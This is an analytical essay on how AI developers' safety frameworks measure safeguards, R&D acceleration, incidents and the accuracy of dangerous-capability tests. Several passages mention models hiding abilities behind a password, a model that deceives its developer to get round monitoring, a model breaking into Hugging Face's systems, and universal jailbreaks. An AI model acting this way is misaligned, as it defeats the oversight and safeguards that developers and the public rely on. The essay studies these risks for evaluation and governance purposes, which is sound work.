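Once a capability test shows that a model has reached a threshold, the developer needs evidence about its safeguards, which a better capability test can't provide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A test of what the underlying model knows about biology applies equally to both forms, but the risk from each also depends on its safeguards and on who can use it.

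The EU Code requires companies to test their safeguards under attack. A good result mainly shows what medical researchers call efficacy, which is how well a treatment works in a controlled trial. It is weaker evidence of effectiveness, which is how well the treatment works in ordinary use. A filter that blocks nearly every attack in a test can protect people less well in practice if attackers find new methods or the filter doesn't run on all of the traffic.

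### OpenAI's Safeguards Report

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can't deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. For a model with Critical capability, safeguards must also meet this standard during development.

OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways the harm could happen in the planned deployment. For each one, it then chooses safeguards, a method for measuring how well each safeguard works, and an "efficacy threshold". The framework gives no thresholds, so the numbers in this table are invented. The safeguards match three kinds that OpenAI lists against malicious users.

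| Route to harm | Safeguard | What testers measure | Efficacy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice asks the model for help with a weapon | Refusals and filters | Share of test requests that get a useful answer | Below 0.1% |
| A user gets past the filters and continues | Monitoring and account bans | Time from the first useful answer to a ban | Under one hour |
| Someone poses as a researcher to get fuller access | Identity checks | Share of false test applications that succeed | Below 1% |

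The resulting Safeguards Report has to cover the routes to harm and their safeguards, how well the safeguards work, the assessed residual risk, and any notable limitations. Organising the evidence by route helps developers spot routes that have no safeguard or only an untested one, although it can't help them find routes nobody thought of.

The required contents don't explicitly include the efficacy thresholds or whether the safeguards met them. If 0.3% of the test requests in the example got a useful answer, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could still recommend release. The group considers the model's capability, the threat, the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't define how low a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimized.

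But the burden of proof is stricter than it is below the threshold, where the absence of an alarm can be enough. The group can recommend deployment if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, so poor evidence should count against release. If the group isn't confident, it can ask for more testing or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment.

Safeguards usually work in layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes (isolated computing environments) for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models used internally, and protections against misuse for models released publicly. Layers can help a lot, but measuring each one separately can overstate their combined strength. If two filters each stop 99% of attacks and fail independently, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. If every attack that fools the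 first filter also fools the second, 1 in 100 gets through. Testers need to attack all the layers together.

The 2025 framework has no safeguard standard for Critical models. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The update was still in progress in August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead. That overhead is substantial, but it doesn't show how many attacks the monitoring would catch.

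### Google DeepMind's residual risk assessment

Google DeepMind assesses residual risk when a model reaches a tracked or critical level, and adds a safety case at a critical level. For misuse, this applies only to external deployment, but for automated AI research and misalignment it also applies to high-risk internal deployment.

The misuse assessment "could" take into account:

- how effective the safeguards are
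- how likely misuse is, whether the model may become more capable, whether people may get around the safeguards, and what the consequences would be
- how widely Google DeepMind will deploy the model
- what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them
- how often related incidents have happened and how severe they were

Testers can measure a large part of the first factor. For much of the rest, Google DeepMind relies on what its framework calls "expert-driven estimates of other parameters". These estimates can easily matter more than the measurement. Suppose tests show that 0.1% of attacks succeed, but experts think there could be 1 to 100 serious attackers. The estimated risk then varies by a factor of 100, and measuring the success rate more precisely won't narrow that range.

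Google DeepMind may accept weaker safeguards if data suggest that people rarely attempt this kind of misuse. But people may have rarely tried to make weapons with earlier models because those models weren't much help. A low rate of past attempts is therefore weak evidence of how often people will try with a model that has just become useful for it.

The appropriate internal governance function reviews the safety case and must find the residual risk acceptable before external release. The framework doesn't specify what the safety case must contain or how strong its evidence must be. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. A company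 could therefore reasonably write a safety case before it knows how to write a conclusive one, but the label shouldn't give readers as much confidence as they would have in an aircraft's safety case.

Google DeepMind's standard for acceptable risk also takes into account how safeguards affect innovation. Safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Two companies could therefore agree about how much risk remains but disagree about whether it is acceptable, because one thinks stronger safeguards would hinder innovation too much.

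### What Anthropic's Risk Reports must contain

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. The report must describe the threats it considered, the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards and their effectiveness. It must then give Anthropic's reasoning and conclusions on three matters:

1. The absolute risk from each threat that remains after safeguards. "Absolute" means that the risk doesn't count as smaller because other companies' models pose it too.
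2. The overall risk.
3. Whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so, why.

Keeping these conclusions separate lets a reader accept the first and reject the third. A company that admitted to a significant risk of a biological attack would still have to acknowledge that risk, whatever the model's medical benefits. But the policy doesn't require numbers or explain how to combine the threats into an overall risk or weigh that risk against the benefits. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, so a company that earns money from its models also judges whether their benefits are large enough.

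For weapons that are already known, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent" through jailbreaking. This standard is sensible because it allows for an occasional failure but not for a method that attackers can keep using. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet the standard itself, explaining that attackers adapt.

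Anthropic must also report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier descriptions of them. These reports are needed because even a safeguard that passed all its tests may not be running.

### What Anthropic measured and judged in August 2026

Anthropic's second report under this policy, published on August 14, 2026, covers the period up to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

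This measures coverage. Attacking the filters wouldn't have revealed the gap, because testers make sure a filter is on before attacking it. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests in testing, but 1% of all traffic bypasses it in use. If dangerous requests are as common in that 1% as elsewhere, about 1.1% of them will get past, 11 times the rate in testing. Attackers who know about the gap can send all their requests through it.

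The 133 million figure alone doesn't show how dangerous the gap was, because that also depends on whether any of the contractors wanted to make a weapon, whether the model would have refused to help them anyway, and how much its help would have mattered. Anthropic can look for evidence about the first two in its records, but it has to use its judgment for the third.

The report's best-known conclusion was also a judgment. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). There is no formula for turning those incidents into a risk level, so readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has increased, but not by how much.

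Outside reviewers can check whether such a judgment follows from the evidence. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested a review of the August report and argues that the Trust should at least request one next time. Anthropic's previous report, in February, concluded that the catastrophic risk from research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable Anthropic models was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. METR had significant concerns about the overall argument and about how Anthropic interpreted some of its results. Even so, the risk may have been very low.

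### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers attack a model's safeguards 3,000 times and every attempt fails. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^3,000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.1%. After *n* failures and no successes, this bound is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three".

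The rule assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers tried only 10 ideas and reworded each one 300 times, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, they have 10 independent results rather than 3,000. The upper bound is then about 26%.

Even if the attempts are independent, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Real attackers learn from their failures, repeat what works and share it. In its May 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic called "highly effective universal jailbreaks" the most concerning techniques. These get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field despite the safeguards. Suppose 1 idea in 10,000 leads to such a jailbreak. Testers who try 3,000 independent ideas will find none about 74% of the time. Once an attacker finds one and tells others, their success rate could be close to 100% until the developer fixes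 the problem. The 0.1% bound would have been correct for a randomly chosen idea, but almost useless for predicting how often real attackers succeed.

Skilled people who have time to adapt and a reason to succeed provide better evidence. Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its biological filters, and it has compared their results with those of its own automated attack system. The comparison used the same 8 questions and 3 generations of filters for both, according to Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap update. Based on the results, Anthropic considers its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" completed early. Testing several generations is useful because a result for one filter may not apply to its replacement. Still, there are attackers that neither the outsiders nor the automated system can represent, such as a well-funded group that keeps its discoveries secret.

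The success rate of dangerous requests also doesn't measure how much harm to expect. If people made 100,000 dangerous requests a year and 0.1% succeeded, 100 would get a useful answer. All 100 might come from curious people with no laboratory, or one might come from a capable group that needed only that answer. The expected harm depends on facts that further testing of the filter doesn't reveal: how many serious attackers there are, how much the answers help them, whether they can do the rest of the work, and how many people an attack would hurt.

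### When other models already offer the capability

A developer argues from marginal risk when it claims that releasing its model would add little danger because other models already offer the same help. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% because of one company's poorly protected model, and would rise to 2.1% if a second company released its own. The absolute risk is high, but the second company adds only 0.1 percentage points. Its safeguards can't bring the total below 2%, however good they are.

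Without the marginal argument, the company needs evidence that its own safeguards work. If it makes that argument, it must show that the rival's model is about as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the people who would misuse the new model could use the rival's instead. The company has much less access to this evidence. It can test what the rival's model answers, but it can't easily see how the rival monitors users or how often it bans them.

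OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and assess that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim to be more protective. However, the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions, and the framework doesn't attach the same conditions there. OpenAI could perhaps accept weaker safeguards that way without announcing an adjustment.

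Google DeepMind's policy has fewer conditions. It lists other public models as one factor in the misuse assessment and doesn't require a public acknowledgement when that factor affects the result. The corresponding list for automated research and misalignment omits this factor. This makes sense because an attacker can switch to a rival's model, but the rival's model doesn't make it any safer for a developer to run its own misaligned model.

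Anthropic has to disclose the most. It must report the absolute risk in every case. If it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must also compare its models with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe both the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

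It makes sense to consider marginal risk, because if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict filters may inconvenience vaccine researchers without stopping anyone dangerous. But the same argument can also justify an outcome nobody would choose. Suppose two companies have equally capable and poorly protected models. Each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own model would achieve little while the other remains available. Both models then stay on the market, even though protecting both would greatly reduce the risk.

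The argument also weakens OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. Newer chatbots don't affect whether a model has reached the High level, but OpenAI can consider them when it decides how strong the safeguards must be. A model could be well past the threshold and still need safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful competitor, as long as OpenAI judged that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

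## Which provisions ask for evidence from real use?

Only a few provisions depend on evidence of what happens when people use a model outside a test. Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research rely on this evidence most, because a developer can see whether its own research is getting faster. The EU Code and the US state laws also require companies to report serious incidents. These reports can reveal that a test missed something, but the number of reports doesn't show whether testing reduces harm.

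### Thresholds based on the pace of research

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and a model can reach any of the three through its effect on real research. Anthropic worries about this kind of AI because faster progress could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly.

| Company | Threshold based on real use | Other ways to reach this or a related threshold |
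|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model "has been used to accelerate AI development", and progress has become substantially faster than in the past | A separate level, in the September 2025 wording, covers models that can fully automate a research team's work |
| Anthropic | AI progress is at least twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation | Anthropic expects such a doubling, or its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
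| OpenAI, Critical | A model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months | OpenAI has an agent that is better than any human research scientist |

OpenAI calls its first criterion a lagging indicator, because it shows a change only after it has happened, and its second a leading indicator. A model needs to meet only one of them. The lower level, High, is also defined by the model's effect, which must be equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High.

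Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of progress in one. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, so "effective" computing power grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Automation only has to be a "plausible" cause of a substantial part of the doubling, which is a low bar but a reasonable one for a warning.

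Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all the extra progress. In Anthropic's example, algorithmic efficiency would have to triple three times in a year instead of once, for a 27-fold gain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve at two to three times their old pace.

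But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and calls the figure very uncertain. On the same assumptions, a company whose researchers had become three times as productive would progress only about 1.4 times as fast, well short of Anthropic's threshold.

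### Why developers can observe this but not weapons

A developer can't let novices try to build a weapon, and it rarely learns what a real attacker did with the model's answers. In AI research, the developer is the user. It knows which tasks its staff gave the model and how quickly its models were improving before. It can see the effect before any harm occurs, because faster research doesn't hurt anyone directly.

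Google DeepMind gives another reason. Its tests for other risks have to allow for outsiders who put more work into elicitation. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Its ordinary work therefore elicits much of what a model can do in this area, so it can use its own progress as evidence alongside evaluations.

This is evidence of uplift in real use, which is much closer to harm than a quiz score. But it is still a claim about the model, and it doesn't show that the company's evaluations would have predicted the acceleration or that measuring it made anyone safer.

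Observation also takes time. If the pace of progress doubles and the company needs six months of benchmark results to be sure, by then it will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough public attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

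METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

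Anthropic's threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, so the index alone can't show whether the company has crossed it. The result also depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says that last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

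Including unreleased models also changed the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9, so an outsider with only the public scores could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

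It is harder to work out how much of the speed-up is due to AI, because there is no identical company doing the same research without it. METR had to compare Anthropic with its own past and rule out other explanations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

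Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose whether those conclusions depended on redacted material. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the project, notes that Anthropic also redacted the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

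Even so, this is a much better basis for a conclusion than Anthropic had in February. METR criticised that month's risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, on a subject people are known to estimate badly. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

The assessment also provides some evidence about whether people's beliefs changed. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A forecast like Greenblatt's is useful because it records what someone believed before seeing the evidence. But these were outside researchers, and their surprise doesn't show that the evidence changed what Anthropic's own decision-makers believed.

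### "Less than two" in August

The first dispute over this evidence was about one sentence in Anthropic's public August risk report, where the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

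METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. A reader of the public report couldn't have known whether "less than two" meant 1.2, which is far from the threshold, or 1.97, which is within any reasonable margin of error. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

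These positions are compatible because a warning threshold should come before serious danger. The disagreement still matters because a developer interpreting its own ambiguous data can often report a number just below the threshold. Using a range instead of a single number would have avoided much of this problem.

### A threshold met by expectation

Zinner traces how Anthropic changed its position over the following weeks in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold.

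Anthropic based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the decision concerns where Anthropic's research is heading, not just that model.

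Cotra, by contrast, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", judging from METR's report and the wording of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic hasn't accepted that the observed evidence is enough. The policy treats the two routes alike, so the disagreement affects what kind of evidence supports the finding, but not whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

Anthropic was right to include expectations in the rule. A developer that waits for proof from a lagging indicator could spend months developing more capable models before it takes the precautions meant for them. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of the redactions. If Anthropic published a prediction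 such as "2.5 times the old pace by June 2027", others could at least check later whether it was right.

### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company examined how much its staff use coding agents, how researchers spend their time, and outputs such as experiments, code changes and scores on its own version of the capabilities index. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results for tasks that agents completed without human help:

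| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 of agent computing in a day. That figure measures how heavily they rely on agents, not how much they gain from them.

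These tasks come from real work, so OpenAI doesn't have to argue that a benchmark resembles its research. But the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. If researchers learned which jobs agents do well and gave them more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents were no better. If researchers gave agents harder jobs as the agents improved, the figures would understate the improvement.

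Success on tasks also differs from the pace of progress, which OpenAI's lagging indicator measures. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). To make it five times as fast, agents would have to do 80% of the work instantly. This calculation leaves out extra experiments that become worthwhile when agents are cheap, but it shows that a doubled success rate can fall far short of a fivefold speed-up. Scores on OpenAI's capabilities index are closer to what the indicator requires, because they track how quickly the models improve.

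### Monitoring after release

For risks other than research acceleration, the developer isn't the main user, so it has to look for evidence beyond its own use. Measure 3.5 of the EU Code requires companies to monitor their models after release and gather information about their capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. Companies use this information to decide whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The measure's examples include collecting user feedback, running bug bounties, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

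Monitoring could produce better evidence than a list of incidents because a company that keeps logs knows how many conversations it examined. For example, it could report that 3 in every million conversations contained a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and that 1 in 50 of those attempts got a useful answer. The Code doesn't require companies to report such rates. Companies also can't monitor how people use a model that they have downloaded and run on their own computers.

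Google DeepMind's framework also provides for post-market monitoring, but only "as appropriate", and the company "strives" to learn from it. Neither document specifies how much misuse the monitoring must be able to detect.

### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the Code requires companies to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The first report is due within a few days of the company learning, or suspecting with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. California and New York have their own deadlines for reporting what both call "critical safety incidents".

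| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
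| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the Code, the company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must describe the chain of events, the harm and, as far as it can, the root cause. These details could help others learn why the safeguards failed.

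SB 53's definition is narrower. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control over a model only if this leads to death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition may therefore not cover a model that breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The Code would probably treat that as a serious cybersecurity breach.

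The public has seen very little of what companies report. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year, starting January 1, 2027. People learned about the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI confirmed it.

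### Why counting incidents isn't enough

Incident totals can't show whether safety has improved without a measure of use and an estimate of how many incidents went unreported. Suppose companies report 10 serious incidents in one year and 20 in the next. If people used the models three times as much in the second year, the rate of reported incidents per use fell by a third. If companies reported a quarter of their incidents in the first year and half in the second, the true number was 40 in both years.

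Drug regulators have a similar problem with doctors' reports of suspected side effects. The reports are useful for finding unexpected dangers, but regulators can't use them to calculate how common a side effect is, because they don't know how many cases went unreported.

Comparing companies doesn't show whether testing prevented harm. The developer with the best monitoring may find the most incidents, and the developer with the most capable models may have both the most thorough tests and the most serious misuse. To measure the effect of testing, researchers would need to know how many incidents the same models would have caused without it.

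For the rarest harms, even perfect reporting would take too long to show whether better testing had reduced the risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack were 2% and better testing cut it to 1%, the chance of ten years without an attack would rise only from about 82% to 90%. Ten years without an attack would be the most likely result with or without the better testing.

A single incident can still be very informative about earlier tests. If a developer has concluded that a model lacks a dangerous capability and someone then uses the model in a way that requires it, the incident reveals a false negative that the developer would otherwise struggle to find. Under the EU Code, companies should consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments when they set their safety margins, and a list of these false negatives would help them start. SB 53 doesn't require developers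 to check whether their evaluations should have predicted the incidents they report to California.

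## Do published evaluations establish even accuracy?

Published evaluations for chemical and biological weapons mostly don't establish accuracy. Developers publish a model's scores, often next to those of human experts, but not how often their tests miss a model that can help a novice or flag one that can't. They can't calculate those error rates without models whose true abilities they already know. In cybersecurity, testers can at least watch an attack succeed. The problem is more pressing in 2026 because the newest models beat experts on a standard virology test and show more signs of recognising that they are being tested.

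### What would count as the truth

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need some models that can help a novice make a weapon, some that can't, and a way to tell them apart that doesn't depend on the test. If they had only capable models, a test that flagged every model would look perfect.

A real attack could prove that a model is able to help with one, but the absence of attacks would leave the question open. A trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model comes closer to a usable reference standard, although harmless work is still a proxy for harmful work. Expert opinion is the easiest to get, but experts would be estimating the same thing the test is supposed to measure.

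A benchmark score without any of these is evidence at the technical level. Suppose a model answers 58% of the questions correctly, repeated runs give between 57% and 59%, and the graders agree. The developer can be confident in the 58% but still doesn't know whether a model has to score 30%, 58% or 90% before it can help a novice.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory OpenAI test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, OpenAI can measure how well the model predicts real experiments with little worry that it has memorised them. But predicting experiments and helping to make a weapon are different abilities, and even with known right answers, the test can't show how closely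 one follows the other.

Some tests can't be graded reliably. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. It acknowledges that the automatic grader may pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might. It is "increasingly concerned" that the results aren't "meaningful proxies" for whether the designs are biologically viable, and it plans to retire the test. The test's threshold for concern is also very high, since a model raises even "low concern" only if it meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one pathogen, and even a model that succeeded with nine would fall below the threshold.

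### Comparing models with experts

Developers often interpret a model's benchmark score by comparing it with experts' scores. A common example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory protocols. Experts averaged 22.1% on it, according to Anthropic, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, write that a score below expert level can be a natural threshold for ruling out risk. The comparison makes scores easier to interpret, but an expert who gets 22% on this test could presumably still teach a novice a great deal, so a model that scored 20% might be able to as well. The right cut-off could also be far above 22%, if novices mostly fail for reasons that the questions don't cover. To find the right cut-off, researchers would have to compare models' scores with what novices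 achieve using those models.

The experts and the model also have to take the same test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But they point out that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to find every correct answer, while the model only had to choose one.

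### Using deep dives to check automated tests

OpenAI's deep dives, such as laboratory studies and expert assessments, could provide a partial reference standard if they were reliable and covered models that passed the automated tests as well as models that failed.

Anthropic's expert assessments of Mythos 5.1 show how hard it is to get reliable results from a small panel. Experts in biology and chemistry developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two of the chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, roughly a 3 on this scale, while a third expert gave it a 0. They may have disagreed partly because they worked on different scenarios, but a developer can't treat their average as the correct rating without knowing why they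 disagreed.

Anthropic also commissioned an exercise that tested what people could produce. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to develop a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. The two teams with plant disease specialists narrowly outscored the other three overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise didn't test that opinion.

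Anthropic relied on these assessments to conclude that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary from September 2026, agrees with the conclusion but notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. It also criticises Anthropic for not disclosing any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

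A developer could learn more by running both an automated test and a deep dive on models of very different ability. The automated test would have some support if the weakest models did poorly on both and the strongest did well on both. Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, got almost the same virology score, and the biology experts who assessed both rated the newer model as equal or worse. The two methods agree here, but comparing two nearly identical models gives little evidence that the methods would agree on models of very different ability.

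### Models with a known property

Researchers can also create test cases where they know whether a model is hiding an ability. They could train 20 models that are good at biology to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password, then mix them with 20 models that are actually bad at biology. Testers who don't know the password would try to tell which models have the hidden ability. If they correctly identified 18 of the 20 models with it and cleared 16 of the 20 without it, their method would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

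This would be evidence of how accurately testers can find a hidden ability to answer biology questions, but it wouldn't show whether that ability helps novices make weapons. A model that a researcher trained to hide an ability may also be easier or harder to catch than one that learned to hide it on its own.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says, as one step in its argument, that the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" suggests that severe and pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" to exist undetected in its models. The modest wording seems appropriate, because finding problems that researchers created deliberately doesn't guarantee finding others.

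Even with good reference cases, researchers would need many of them. If a test caught 9 of 10 models known to have a capability, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. The test would have to catch about 29 such models in a row to establish that its sensitivity was above 90%. The models would also need to be fairly independent, because a test that misses one model may miss others trained in the same way.

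### How much a negative result proves

In a hypothetical example, a test catches 90% of models that have crossed a danger threshold and correctly clears 80% of those that haven't. If 100 of 1,000 new models have crossed the threshold, the test wrongly clears 10 of them and correctly clears 720 of the other 900. A model it clears therefore has a 10 in 730 chance, or about 1.4%, of having crossed the threshold.

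| Chance before the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 33% |

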